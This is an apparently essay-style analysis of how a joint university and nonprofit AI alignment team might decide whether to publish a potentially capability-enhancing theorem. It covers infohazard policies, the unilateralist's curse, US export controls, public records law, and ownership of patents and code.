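Other people may also find the result independently. Soares conceded that this became more likely the longer MIRI waited, and that the duplicated effort would be a waste. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction and at first vowed to tell nobody, but he correctly assumed that other scientists were doing similar experiments. Governments later kept some nuclear secrets for decades, but they had advantages that an alignment team lacks. A bomb design was hard to replace with another idea, censors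 could recognise the dangerous numbers, and anyone who wanted to use them needed large and conspicuous factories. A developer can use rented computers to test a theorem about training. The risk of rediscovery is a much stronger argument against withholding a result for ten years than against withholding it for six months.

Secrecy also leaves the judgment to insiders, who tend to share the author's fears or ambitions. In the comments on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, one participant argued that publishing even excellent work on the inner circuits of language models had been harmful because it also inspired people to design better architectures. Another replied that such work might also draw many researchers into useful safety research, which would be a huge benefit. When asked how a trusted circle could share research across several organisations, the first participant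 had no better idea than keeping it within a single research group. Soares, who contributed an opinion to the post, would like a large community that shares research freely among its members, keeps it from everyone else and promises not to use it for capabilities, but he said he would need "magic coordination powers" to create one. A joint project between a university and a nonprofit therefore can't rely on having such a community.

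Two other contributors, Neel Nanda and Stephen Casper, argue that if a result would be too risky to publish, researchers should usually have worked on something else. This is sensible when the risk is foreseeable, but the hypothetical team had been working for months before anyone noticed a problem. Nanda also suggests asking before publishing whether the result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models.

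On this evidence, publication is the better default for alignment theory. Someone who wants to hold back a theorem should be able to describe who would use it and how, because a general feeling that deep ideas are dangerous would justify withholding almost anything.

### Five authors and one decision

A well-meaning team can release too much if each member acts alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analysed groups in which any one person can take an action that affects everybody. All of them want the best outcome, but each estimates the action's value with some error. The person with the most optimistic estimate is the one who acts, so the group acts more often than it should, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

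If *N* people each independently have a chance *p* of mistaking a harmful release for a beneficial one, the chance that at least one of them is mistaken is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For five co-authors who are each wrong 10% of the time, this is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. A majority vote would approve the harmful release only if at least three of them were wrong, which happens 0.9% of the time.

Letting any author veto a paper produces the same problem in reverse, because the most pessimistic estimate determines the outcome. Bostrom and colleagues regard the two cases as formally equivalent. With five authors and a 10% error rate, the team blocks a harmless result 41% of the time. The table shows how often such a team makes each kind of mistake.

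| Rule for release | Harmful result released | Harmless result blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one author may publish | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four of five must agree | 0.05% | 8% |
| Any one author may veto | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring four of five votes to publish looks attractive if wrongly releasing a paper would be much worse than wrongly withholding it. In the invented project, however, this rule would let the nonprofit's two staff members together block any paper, and a university research office would probably see that as a sponsor's veto. Under a simple majority, the two would need at least one university author to vote with them to block a paper.

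These figures are probably too optimistic for a question as hard as how a theorem will affect AI capabilities. If each author is wrong 30% of the time, at least one wrongly releases a harmful result in 83% of cases, and a majority does so in 16%. Co-authors also influence one another. If the student always votes with the professor and the engineer with the nonprofit's researcher, the five votes contain only three independent opinions, and the majority's error rate rises from 0.9% to 2.8% even at the original individual error rate of 10%. If all five share a blind spot, no voting rule helps.

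People can also correct for the unilateralist's curse on their own by asking what it would mean if they were the only one in favour of release. In one version of the model, Bostrom and colleagues calculated that when two people are able to act, a careful person should go ahead only if the estimated benefit exceeds about half of the typical error in such estimates. With four people, it should exceed the whole of the typical error. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people wrongly treat the curse as a flaw in every group whose members can act alone.

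A stronger objection comes from history. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* quotes Bostrom and colleagues conceding that it is "not at all clear" that conformity would have had good effects in the past, because mavericks so often began what people now regard as progress. It adds that pressure to conform is already strong enough, and that opponents of an action should point to specific harms. The model also depends on a shared concern for the common good, whereas in the invented project the student also needs a thesis and the engineer wants to ship code. The curse is a reason to choose the voting rule carefully, but it should not count as evidence against whoever disagrees.

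### Conjecture's rules

Some AI organisations already have procedures for hazardous findings. Anthropic has said that it weighs the safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI development, and has a formal review for difficult cases. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) is a more useful model because it sets out the alignment company's actual rules.

The policy covers only information that could accelerate artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Staff mark each project as secret, private or public. Only listed individuals may know about a secret project, and only listed groups may know about a private one. An access document names these individuals or groups and records what they may discuss more widely. One of the company's leaders serves as coordinator and knows every secret.

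Conjecture keeps the lists short because each additional person makes a leak more likely. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping all of the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 21%.

Under Conjecture's policy, a project starts as secret if it could conceivably advance AI capabilities. All members and the coordinator must agree before a secret project becomes private. To make a private project public, all members must agree again and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve. If five members and a coordinator each independently had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless result, the first step alone would block it 47% of the time. Conjecture deliberately favored secrecy because it thought a leak could be catastrophic.

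For joint projects, Conjecture gives each organisation's coordinator access and asks the partners to agree on one or more adjudicators whom both trust. A university and a nonprofit should copy this. A university research office would reject other parts of Conjecture's policy. Conjecture's staff share sensitive information orally where they can, sign nondisclosure agreements and lose their jobs if they leak intentionally. A university with a policy like Stanford's could not join a project that excluded other members of the research group from its central results.

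Conjecture's policy gives five examples of hazardous information but little guidance on harder cases. One reader complained that it describes a process without helping anyone decide which ideas are dangerous. The policy also sets no deadline for deciding whether to release information. Conjecture reviews the policy and the access lists every quarter, but nobody has to check regularly whether a particular secret should stay secret.

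### A procedure for a joint project

A joint team should write its criteria before the research starts, when nobody has a paper to defend. Four questions cover most of the ground:

- Would the result directly help someone to build a more capable system, and by how much?
- How much further work would that person have to do?
- How soon is another group likely to find the same thing?
- What would safety researchers lose if they got the result six months later?

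Numerical thresholds help where the team can agree on them. For instance, it might decide that a saving of less than 10% in computing cost never justifies a hold. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues recommend a questionnaire of this general kind in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, after reviewing how biologists, security researchers and nuclear scientists handle dangerous findings. The team should also be able to publish its criteria, as a university like Stanford would require.

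The agreement should then name the reviewers. Wasil and colleagues propose a board of a company's own safety and security staff, but a joint project needs people from both sides. Three reviewers would be reasonable, with one chosen by the university, one by the nonprofit and an outsider acceptable to both. None of them should be an author, and at least one should have trained large models, since few mathematicians can estimate how valuable a training trick is. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* advises, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." To do this, the reviewers should write down their views separately before they confer, so that the first confident speaker does not sway the others.

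Adding reviewers would average out more errors but make a leak more likely. Conjecture calculates that five authors who are each 95% reliable have a 77% chance of keeping a secret, and that adding three reviewers lowers it to 66%. Bostrom and colleagues noticed the same difficulty. People usually resolve a disagreement by sharing information, which is harder when they disagree about whether to share it.

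The reviewers need a deadline, and 30 days after they receive the material would match the comment period the university is already likely to accept. The review should cover code and conference talks as well as manuscripts. Any member of the team should be able to start a review as soon as they have a concern, because the team may already have presented the result at seminars by the time a manuscript exists.

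If the reviewers still disagree on day 30, the better default is to publish, after at most one 30-day extension for a specific test that could resolve the disagreement. Withholding by default would give one stubborn reviewer a veto and leave harmless results unpublished. Wasil and colleagues do give a reason to hold when in doubt, which is that a team can release a withheld result later but cannot take back a published one. The total of 60 days is below the usual 90-day limit, although a university with narrow rules might accept even this only as a voluntary pause by the authors.

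The reviewers should advise, and the authors should decide by majority whether to follow the advice. Any hold on publication should end on a set date, perhaps six months away, unless a majority of the authors renews it. They should reconsider sooner if another group publishes something similar. In the meantime, they can keep the result in a private, time-stamped repository, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, which would help them show later when they had it.

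None of this binds an author who is determined to publish, and a contract that did would conflict with the university's rules. The team therefore remains partly exposed to the 41% problem. But the procedure can ensure that a dissenter has heard the arguments and knows that the others disagree, which an unwritten understanding among friends does not guarantee.

### The theorem under review

In the invented project, the nonprofit's researcher asks for a review of the theorem. Conjecture gives a specific new theory that leads to techniques for training networks faster as one of its examples of hazardous information, and this theorem would qualify if the researcher is right. The supposed route to misuse, through the arrangement of the training data, is also unusually clear.

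The claim is specific enough for the team to test. The engineer trains pairs of small networks, one on data in the usual random order and the other on data arranged according to the theorem, and records how much computing each needs to reach the same ability. The engineer then repeats the comparison at several larger sizes, since a saving that disappears as networks grow is of little use to a company training very large ones. This work should fit into the 30-day extension.

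The test is itself risky because, if it succeeds, it turns the team's suspicion into a working recipe. Conjecture considers it hazardous even to reveal that someone is interested in a known speed-up, because this draws attention to the idea. The engineer should therefore give the results only to the authors and reviewers until the authors have decided.

If the saving is below the threshold in the criteria, the authors should publish, and the researcher will have had a fair hearing. A large saving that grows with network size would justify a six-month hold, and the professor could no longer call the worry far-fetched. The decision is harder if the saving is moderate in small networks and nobody can check it at a commercial scale. The reviewers should probably favour publication in that case, because the theorem's safety use depends on developers knowing about it, and other groups studying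 sudden jumps could well prove something similar.

The authors may not vote independently. The student depends on the professor for a degree, the postdoc depends on the nonprofit for a salary, and the engineer has no view on the theorem and may follow a colleague. Each of them should send a written opinion to the outside reviewer before the team meets, and the reviewer should report only the totals.

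The library needs its own review because it may be more dangerous than the test cases. A developer looking for the best order of training data could use it to measure how close each candidate brings a network to the next jump, without training every network to the end. The engineer considers the library a harmless measuring tool and will dislike waiting for the review. The concern with the test cases is still that developers could train networks to pass them. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* recommends keeping some tests in reserve for this reason, and the reviewers could ask the team to withhold a few of the networks it designed to fool the library.

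## What the law does to results that are held back

If the authors in the invented project hold back their theorem for six months, they probably break no university rule, but they may bring it under US export controls. These controls apply to transfers abroad of civilian technology with military uses, and the government treats some conversations inside the United States as transfers abroad. The controls don't cover most university research because researchers publish it, so a team that decides not to publish has to check whether they cover its work.

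### The fundamental research exclusion

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technology. Under the fundamental research exclusion in Section 734.8, research results intended for publication fall outside export controls. The policy behind the exclusion dates from a 1985 Reagan administration directive. *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the directive is still current. It keeps the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and makes classification the way to control federally funded work that is too sensitive to release.

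The current text, in BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, has two conditions. The results must come from fundamental research, and the researchers must intend to publish them. It defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share broadly, and "for which the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons".

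Researchers count as intending to publish to the extent that they are free to do so without restriction. They don't need a journal to accept the paper, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. The exclusion also allows three kinds of prepublication review. A sponsor may review a manuscript solely to make sure that it doesn't reveal proprietary information the sponsor supplied. A review solely to protect patent rights is also allowed if it delays publication only temporarily. The third kind concerns scientists who work for federal agencies and federally funded research centres.

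The exclusion covers only a project's results. If the nonprofit lends the team export-controlled software, the software stays controlled even if every result is public. Stanford University may let a researcher agree to keep such material confidential, but only if the secrecy does not disadvantage anyone else on the project and the supplier does not demand limits on publication in return.

Results can also lose the exclusion later. Under a note to the regulation, once "a researcher, institution or company" decides to keep results restricted or proprietary, the results become subject to the export rules if they are otherwise within scope. If the researchers had accepted restrictions on publication, the results qualify for the exclusion again once every restriction has expired or the parties have removed it.

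The word "researcher" in that note matters for alignment work. University policies leave a mathematician fairly free to withhold her own proof, but export law has no similar allowance for choosing to do so.

### Does a hazard veto end the exclusion?

Suppose the nonprofit can veto papers it considers dangerous. Its lawyer might argue that the research is still fundamental, because the definition of fundamental research mentions only proprietary and national security reasons for restricting publication. The nonprofit has nothing to sell and is worried about AI companies, so its veto would be for neither reason.

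This argument is reasonable, but it meets only the first condition. On the second, BIS notes that results are not considered intended for publication "if researchers accept restrictions on its publication", whatever the reason for the restrictions. Hazard review is also missing from the list of permitted reviews. The better reading is therefore that a binding veto takes the results outside the exclusion until the nonprofit gives it up, even if the research itself still counts as fundamental. If the nonprofit really fears that a hostile government will use the theorem, its reason starts to look like national security, and the argument fails on the first condition too.

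The separate rules for military technology are less ambiguous. Under the text quoted by Oklahoma State University, university research is not fundamental if the university or its researchers accept "other restrictions on the publication" of the results. A theorem about training is unlikely to count as military technology, but if it did, a lawyer could not rely on the narrower wording of the civilian definition.

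Guidance for researchers is similar. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, limits the exclusion to projects whose results can be published without approval from sponsors or the government. *Contract Accord 7* (2020), from UIDP, a partnership of universities and companies, lists a sponsor's right to approve publications among the terms a university may be unable to accept. Stony Brook University's *Fundamental Research* is more cautious, stating that a sponsor's power to approve, deny, substantially restrict or indefinitely delay publication "may affect" the exclusion. Neither UIDP nor Stony Brook discusses a veto for safety reasons, and a research office would probably not want to test the question with its own project.

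A veto clause would let the nonprofit block every paper, including those with harmless results, from the day the parties sign, so the researchers wouldn't be free to publish any of them until the nonprofit clears it. Withholding one theorem does much less damage. The regulation protects results "to the extent" that researchers are free to publish them, so the team can probably withhold the theorem and keep the exclusion for the test cases.

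The law is less clear about an advisory review, in which the nonprofit has 30 days to comment and the authors then decide whether to publish. The authors remain free to publish, which is the regulation's main requirement. However, they have agreed to wait, and the regulation allows a sponsor's review to delay publication only for patents. The team could avoid the problem by inviting comments without promising to wait for them. It should not present the hazard review as part of a patent review, because a patent review preserves the exclusion only if its sole purpose is to protect patents.

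The legal status of the authors' own six-month hold is also uncertain. They could argue that they still intend to publish and have only chosen a later date. BIS could answer that they have decided to keep the result restricted, which is enough under its note. A written decision with a publication date would support the authors. A hold that a majority can renew indefinitely looks more like a restriction with each renewal.

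| Arrangement | Are the results outside the export rules? | How clear is the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Patent review with a short delay | Yes | Clear |
| Nonprofit checks for its own confidential information | Yes | Clear |
| Nonprofit comments on misuse; authors decide | Probably | No express permission for a wait |
| Authors hold a result until a fixed date | Uncertain | Depends on whether they still intend to publish |
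| Nonprofit can veto hazardous results | Probably not, until it gives up the veto | Strong wording, but the definition leaves room for argument |
| Authors decide never to publish | No, if the results are otherwise in scope | Clear |

A team that wants an outsider's judgment could also voluntarily submit its work to the US government for prepublication review. The regulation treats the work as intended for publication once the team releases it in line with the review and any controls that follow. Review by a nonprofit's expert panel has no equivalent status. But the team would have to accept the government's conclusion to benefit from this rule, and an alignment researcher may not want to draw an agency's attention to a cheaper way to build stronger AI.

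A private agreement can also cause the university to lose the exclusion, so UIDP advises organisations to prohibit informal side deals between one party and the other's individual employees. If the professor privately promises the nonprofit's director that she will follow the hazard panel's decision, she could put the exclusion at risk without the research office knowing.

### When a licence is needed

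A result that loses the exclusion becomes subject to the regulations, but people can usually still share many things that are subject to them without a licence. According to Mayer Brown, whether a licence is needed depends on the technology, the recipient's nationality and institution, and what the recipient will do with it. A university's export office would normally start by checking the Commerce Control List, where BIS lists items with specific controls.

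Before that, the office has to decide whether a theorem is technology at all. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, a law firm's article on a legal news site, quotes the statutory definition: information "necessary for the development, production or use" of a commodity, software or other technology. Developers already train large networks without the invented theorem, so it is hard to call its bare statement necessary for any of these. Instructions for arranging training data to produce a particular ability are closer to the definition, because a developer would need them to train a network that way.

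The regulation's exclusion of mathematical research is weak evidence that mathematical results can count as technology, since there would otherwise be little point in excluding it. Still, the theorem on its own probably falls outside the definition of technology, though the engineer's results from testing it may well be covered. The code library is a simpler case because the regulations cover software by name.

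A theorem of this kind seems unlikely to need a licence at present, but the government can impose a requirement quickly. Under one provision, BIS may notify a particular person that they need a licence for any item subject to the regulations if it sees an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia. BIS could send such a notice about a withheld result that has lost the exclusion. If the authors publish the result instead, it is outside the regulations, with a partial exception for encryption software.

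On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used this power to order Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the letter, which expressly included deemed exports and foreign persons "wherever located". This covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

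The department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos 5 requirement on June 26, and four days later it lifted the restrictions on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The legal basis was doubtful. Mondaq describes the department's claim of authority over a model itself as novel and notes that the letter did not identify any item for which the models were necessary. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. An unpublished theorem is a much less likely target than a model with hundreds of millions of users. But the order shows that a team cannot rule out a licence requirement just because it finds no matching entry on the control list.

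### Controls on model weights

The invented project's test cases are trained networks, so export rules on weights, the numerical parameters a network learns in training, are also relevant to the team. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for exporting the weights of the most advanced models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

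The announcement did not repeal the rule. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the announcement in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The Commerce Department conceded that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, and GAO concluded that it remained legally in effect. GAO also decided that the promise not to enforce it was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress.

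According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, the control-list entry for model weights. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and could still revise the rule.

The old control applied only to the most advanced models, so none of this would have affected the small networks in the test cases. It matters more to a nonprofit that receives weights from a large developer and shares them with partners abroad. Before the formal rescission, the law firm Pillsbury warned that exporters might face questions about what they sent while the rule was in force but unenforced, because the government has five years to bring a case. It thought companies could argue that they had relied on the announcement.

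### The postdoc on a visa

The law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, called a deemed export. The release can be a conversation, a training session or access to a shared folder. The rule doesn't treat citizens, permanent residents or certain protected persons, such as refugees, as foreign nationals. The postdoc in the invented project is on a visa and so counts as a foreign national.

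While the team intends to publish, the postdoc's nationality does not affect her access to the results. The authors can also send a draft to colleagues abroad. The rules on published information in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) cover manuscripts that authors submit for publication and send to "domestic or foreign co-authors", journal reviewers, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research.

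Once the authors decide to withhold the theorem, the exclusion may no longer apply. The postdoc already knows the proof, and the team shared it with her while the exclusion applied, so those conversations should not be a problem. Sharing new material could be. Suppose the engineer's tests show that arranging the data in a certain order saves a great deal of computing, and the authors vote to withhold the finding. Giving the postdoc the detailed results would be a deemed export if they count as controlled technology, and emailing them to a reviewer in another country would be an ordinary export.

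She probably would not need a licence today, but someone at the university has to establish this, and the answer may depend on her citizenship. The authors should ask the export office before they vote on a hold, while the exclusion still clearly applies. The office will need to know where the private repository is, who can open it and what passports they hold. It may also want to see the nonprofit's memo on possible misuse. The memo was never meant for publication, and if it explains how to exploit the theorem, it could itself be technology.

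The team cannot solve the problem by limiting the withheld work to Americans. Berkeley Lab and UIDP both treat citizenship limits on a research team as grounds for losing the exclusion, so the limit could damage the rest of the project. It would also shut the postdoc out of a theorem she helped prove. If holding the result back required a licence for the postdoc, the team would have a strong reason to publish, obtain the licence first, or move the sensitive part out of the project.

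### Pressure on the exclusion in 2026

In March 2026 Mayer Brown warned universities that the government might be narrowing its long-standing approach to fundamental research. The evidence mostly concerned funding and disclosure. Over the previous year, the National Science Foundation had restricted awards to people and institutions associated with certain foreign talent recruitment programmes, the Education Department had opened a new portal for reporting foreign gifts and contracts, and the Defense Department had announced tighter security for the fundamental research it funds. Congress had also considered requiring universities to track some Pentagon-funded researchers after they left their jobs, but did not enact the proposal.

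In August the Defense Department said it would investigate whether 30 US schools were collaborating with Chinese institutions named on its "1286 list" of foreign bodies it considers a risk to research security. The Straits Times' *Lawmaker calls for US research funding curbs on more Chinese schools* reports that the chairman of the House committee on China asked in October for 58 more Chinese schools and 62 laboratories to be added. The chairman also wants Congress to pass the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act. Financial Express' *What is the SIRA Act* explains that the act would put government-wide limits on federally funded collaborations with entities on US restricted lists.

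These measures attach conditions to federal money and leave the wording of section 734.8, which dates from 2016, unchanged. A project funded by a nonprofit is therefore less exposed, but some risk remains because the Defense Department may not fund an institution that works with a listed Chinese university. If the postdoc still has a post at a listed university, the research office might worry about its own university's other grants, even though the theorem will be posted online immediately. The professor should ask about such ties when she assembles the team.

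### Public records requests

A public university that doesn't publish a result may still have to release it to someone who requests it. People have a legal right to request documents from public universities in the United States and from most universities in Britain, with exemptions that vary by jurisdiction. American private universities and nonprofits are mostly not subject to these laws, so the nonprofit may never have dealt with such a request.

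The hazard memo is the document most likely to cause trouble. Only a specialist can understand a draft of the theorem, but the memo would explain in plain language who could misuse the theorem and how. When the nonprofit's researcher emails the memo to the professor, a copy enters the university's files. Marking it confidential may not help, because a university generally cannot contract out of a disclosure law.

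Before anyone writes the memo, the team should ask the university's records officer whether unfinished research is exempt, and whether an exemption would still apply if the team decided never to publish. An exemption meant to let researchers finish and publish their work first is a poor fit for a result they plan to withhold. The team should also ask how the law treats papers from an outside partner.

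The nonprofit could keep the memo on its own systems and let the university's authors read it there. That reduces the number of copies, but some laws also cover documents that another body holds on a university's behalf. The reviewers should still give the university a short written record of their decision and its end date. The record should leave out the technical details of how the finding could be misused. The authors will want it if the export office later asks whether they intended to publish.

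## Who owns the results and under what licence

A six-month hold works only if the people who agreed to it control the work. Often they don't, because a university or employer owns much of what its researchers make and can release code while the authors are still debating whether to. How much control anyone has depends on what the project has produced.

### What the law lets anyone own

Nobody can own a theorem. American courts treat mathematical truths as abstract ideas, which can't be patented, and the European Patent Convention excludes mathematical methods as such. Copyright in the paper doesn't stop a reader from restating the proof and using the result. Before publication, researchers can control a theorem only by keeping it secret, and no licence can restore that control afterwards.

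A training method built on the theorem, such as a way of ordering data that saves computing, may be patentable. In the United States, a patent claim that merely adds a computer to a formula will fail, but a claim to a specific improvement in how networks train has a better chance. The applications a patent could cover are therefore the ones the nonprofit fears.

Copyright covers the library's code. In the test cases, it also covers the scripts that train the small networks and the written accounts of how each network behaves. The weights are harder to classify, because American copyright requires a human author and an algorithm set the numbers. If copyright does not cover the weights, a licence attached to them binds only people who have agreed to it as a contract, which excludes someone who gets a copy from a third party without agreeing to the licence. A team that wants to keep a few test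 networks in reserve should therefore not release them.

### Who owns each output by default

Universities usually have separate rules for inventions and for writing. Under a patent policy like Stanford's, the university would own the training method unless it waived its claim, whether the professor, the student or the nonprofit's engineer thought of the method.

Under the University of California's copyright policy, academics own their scholarly writing. But the university owns any "sponsored work", a work first produced under a written agreement between the university and a sponsor, unless the agreement provides otherwise. Sponsored works normally include software and technical reports, but not journal articles based on the findings. A student who owns the copyright in their thesis probably does not own code they wrote as a paid assistant on a sponsored project.

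The nonprofit owns its engineer's code because, in the United States, an employer is the legal author of what employees write as part of their jobs. The engineer who wants to post the library by the end of the month may need permission from the nonprofit as well as the university.

| Output | Who made it | Likely owner without a special agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | Professor, student, postdoc, nonprofit's researcher | Nobody; the authors own the paper, and the nonprofit may own its researcher's share |
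| Library code | Postdoc and student | University, as a sponsored work |
| Library code | Engineer | Nonprofit |
| Training method, if patentable | Anyone on the team | University under a policy like Stanford's, perhaps with a rival claim from the nonprofit |
| Weights of the test networks | Produced by the team's training runs | Uncertain |

The rival claim arises because the nonprofit's employment contracts probably give it the same inventions that the university expects to receive from its staff.

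### Stanford v. Roche

The best-known dispute over an invention promised twice concerned a test for HIV. Mark Holodniy, a research fellow at Stanford in the late 1980s, signed a form saying he would "agree to assign" his inventions to the university. His supervisor then arranged for him to visit Cetus, a California company that had developed a technique for copying small amounts of genetic material. Cetus first had him sign a visitor's confidentiality agreement, which used the words "do hereby assign" and covered the ideas and inventions he made as a consequence of his access.

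Holodniy worked at Cetus for about nine months and helped devise a way to measure the amount of HIV in a patient's blood. Stanford later patented methods based on this research. In 2005, Stanford sued Roche, which had bought the relevant part of Cetus's business and sold test kits.

In 2009 the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, decided that Stanford's form was only a promise to transfer rights later, while the company's form transferred them as soon as the invention existed. Holodniy therefore had no rights left when he signed the patent over to Stanford. Stanford argued that the Bayh-Dole Act had made it the owner because federal money had supported the research. In *Stanford v. Roche* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two, holding that an invention belongs first to the inventor and that the Act does not automatically transfer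 it to the university. The Supreme Court did not review how the lower court had read the two forms, so the rule about wording still rests on the Federal Circuit's decision.

Suppose the professor spends a month at the nonprofit's office and signs a visitor form when she arrives. If the form contains "hereby assign" and her university contract contains only "agree to assign", the nonprofit could own her share of the training method, and neither institution might notice for years. In response to the case, the University of California changed its form to a present assignment in 2011. A professor who had already signed a form like that would have no rights left to assign to the nonprofit and could not keep the promise she made in the visitor form.

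She should send the visitor form to the technology transfer office before her visit, or cross out the assignment clause. A nonprofit that only wants to protect its unpublished notes needs a promise of confidentiality, not rights to her inventions. By the same reasoning, if the engineer's employment contract already contains a present assignment to the nonprofit, a university form signed later transfers nothing, regardless of the university's policy. Both partners should compare the wording of their staff contracts and then state in the project agreement who will own what.

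### When both partners own the work

Stanford lost its case against Roche because Roche had become a co-owner of the patents. American law gives each co-owner a great deal of freedom to act alone, so co-ownership may be a less sensible compromise between a university and a nonprofit than it seems.

Under the US Patent Act, each co-owner of a patent may make, use and sell the invention without asking the others or sharing the proceeds, unless they have agreed otherwise. Each can also grant non-exclusive licences. Anyone who helps conceive even one of a patent's claims normally counts as an inventor of the whole patent, so one useful suggestion might give these rights to the engineer or the engineer's employer. A co-owner usually can't sue an infringer unless all the others join the lawsuit.

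Copyright has a similar rule for a joint work, one whose authors intended their contributions to merge into a single whole. Each co-owner may grant non-exclusive licences but must share any profits with the others. An exclusive licence needs everyone's consent. If the postdoc and the engineer wrote the library as a joint work, either owner could put it under a free licence. There would be no profits to share, and the other owner could not withdraw the permission from people who had already relied on it. If the two wrote separate modules, each institution controls only its own, although the engineer could still post the nonprofit's modules.

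An owner who favours openness can therefore override one who favours restriction. If the university wanted to sell an exclusive licence to a company, the nonprofit could make that licence worthless by giving the library away. Or the nonprofit might fear that the library will help developers, and the university could license it to one of them anyway. Co-ownership doesn't let the nonprofit prevent this. It needs a contract in which both sides promise not to grant licences alone. Even then, if the university breaks its promise, the nonprofit may have only a claim for damages after the code has spread.

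A cautious partner has more control over licensing in Britain than in America. A co-owner of a British patent may use the invention but cannot license it without the other owners' consent, and licensing a jointly owned British copyright also requires every owner's consent. If a team has members in both countries, either partner could be free to license the work alone under American copyright but need the other's consent under British copyright. It is simpler for one partner to own each output and give the other a broad licence.

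### If federal money is involved

The Bayh-Dole Act applies to an invention if an inventor conceived it, or first made it work, in research that a federal agency helped to fund, even if a nonprofit also sponsored the research. For example, a training method developed in a nonprofit-sponsored project may be subject to the Act if a National Science Foundation grant pays a professor's summer salary for the same research.

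The university must then tell the agency about the invention within two months of hearing about it from the inventor. It normally has two more years to decide whether to keep ownership. If it keeps ownership, it must seek a patent, share royalties with the inventors and give the government a free, irrevocable licence to use the invention or have others use it on the government's behalf. It generally can't transfer ownership to another organisation without the agency's approval, so it should check who is funding the project before promising the nonprofit full ownership of any inventions.

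The Act's purpose also conflicts with a hazard hold. An agency may require the university to license an invention to others if the university is not taking effective steps to put it to use. A university that patented the training method and refused all licences on safety grounds would fit that description well, though an agency would have to consider the method worth the procedure.

None of this applies to the theorem, since the Act covers inventions that can be patented or otherwise legally protected. The team can avoid most of the complications by keeping federally funded time out of the applied work, with timesheets to prove it. If it cannot, the research office should see the federal award before the partners settle their terms.

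### How patents affect the timetable

In the United States, an inventor who publishes before applying for a patent still has one year to apply. Europe has no general grace period, only narrow exceptions, such as when someone discloses the invention by abusing the inventor's trust. A public code repository or an open seminar can count as publication.

If the engineer posts the library on 1 March, and it reveals the training method, the university loses the right to patent the method in Europe that day and has until the following 1 March to apply in the United States. It can protect both rights by filing a provisional application on 28 February. The US patent office doesn't examine or publish this placeholder, which lapses after 12 months unless the applicant files a full application. A competent lawyer can prepare one in days if the team has written the method down clearly, so the university's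 interest in patents rarely justifies delaying release for the full 90 days that a policy like Stanford's allows. A project that has already decided to give the library away can skip the patent and save the fee.

Patent offices publish most applications 18 months after the first filing date. An American applicant who promises not to file abroad can ask the office not to publish the application, but it becomes public if the office grants the patent.

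A patent is a bad way to keep a hazardous method secret, because the applicant must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to carry it out. The published application would therefore explain how to reach new abilities with less computing. The owner could refuse to license the method to AI developers, but an American patent gives no rights over training that happens in another country. Even where the patent applies, an outsider would find little evidence that a developer had ordered its data in the patented way inside its own data centre.

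A patent might restrain a large American company whose employees could report an infringement, but that is a modest benefit to weigh against worldwide publication. The applicant could prevent publication by abandoning the application before the 18 months are up, but would also give up the patent. The US government can impose a secrecy order on an application if publication would harm national security. The order would also bind the inventors, so the student could not put the method in a thesis and the authors would no longer decide when the hold ended.

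### What funders require

The hypothetical project's only outside funder is a nonprofit with its own donors, and the team may later seek more money for computing. Several funders support both universities and alignment nonprofits, and their ownership terms range from almost none to compulsory release within three months.

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, generally prefers gifts to grants. According to its *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a gift comes with a simple letter, whereas a grant requires an agreement signed by both sides, with the usual clauses on matters such as intellectual property. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 funding call that Schmidt Sciences manages for several funders, states that Schmidt Sciences does not typically seek ownership of intellectual property. Unless a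 grant agreement provides otherwise, the intellectual property stays with the awardee under the awardee's own policies.

This leaves the authors free to hold a result and the technology transfer office free to patent one. The form of the payment may also change who owns the code. At the University of California, a gift letter might not count as the written sponsorship agreement that makes software a sponsored work. However, Schmidt Sciences pays for long projects in one-year instalments that depend on progress reports, and a research office with rules like Harvard's could classify such a gift as a sponsored award. The professor should ask the research office how it classifies the payment before relying on a gift letter.

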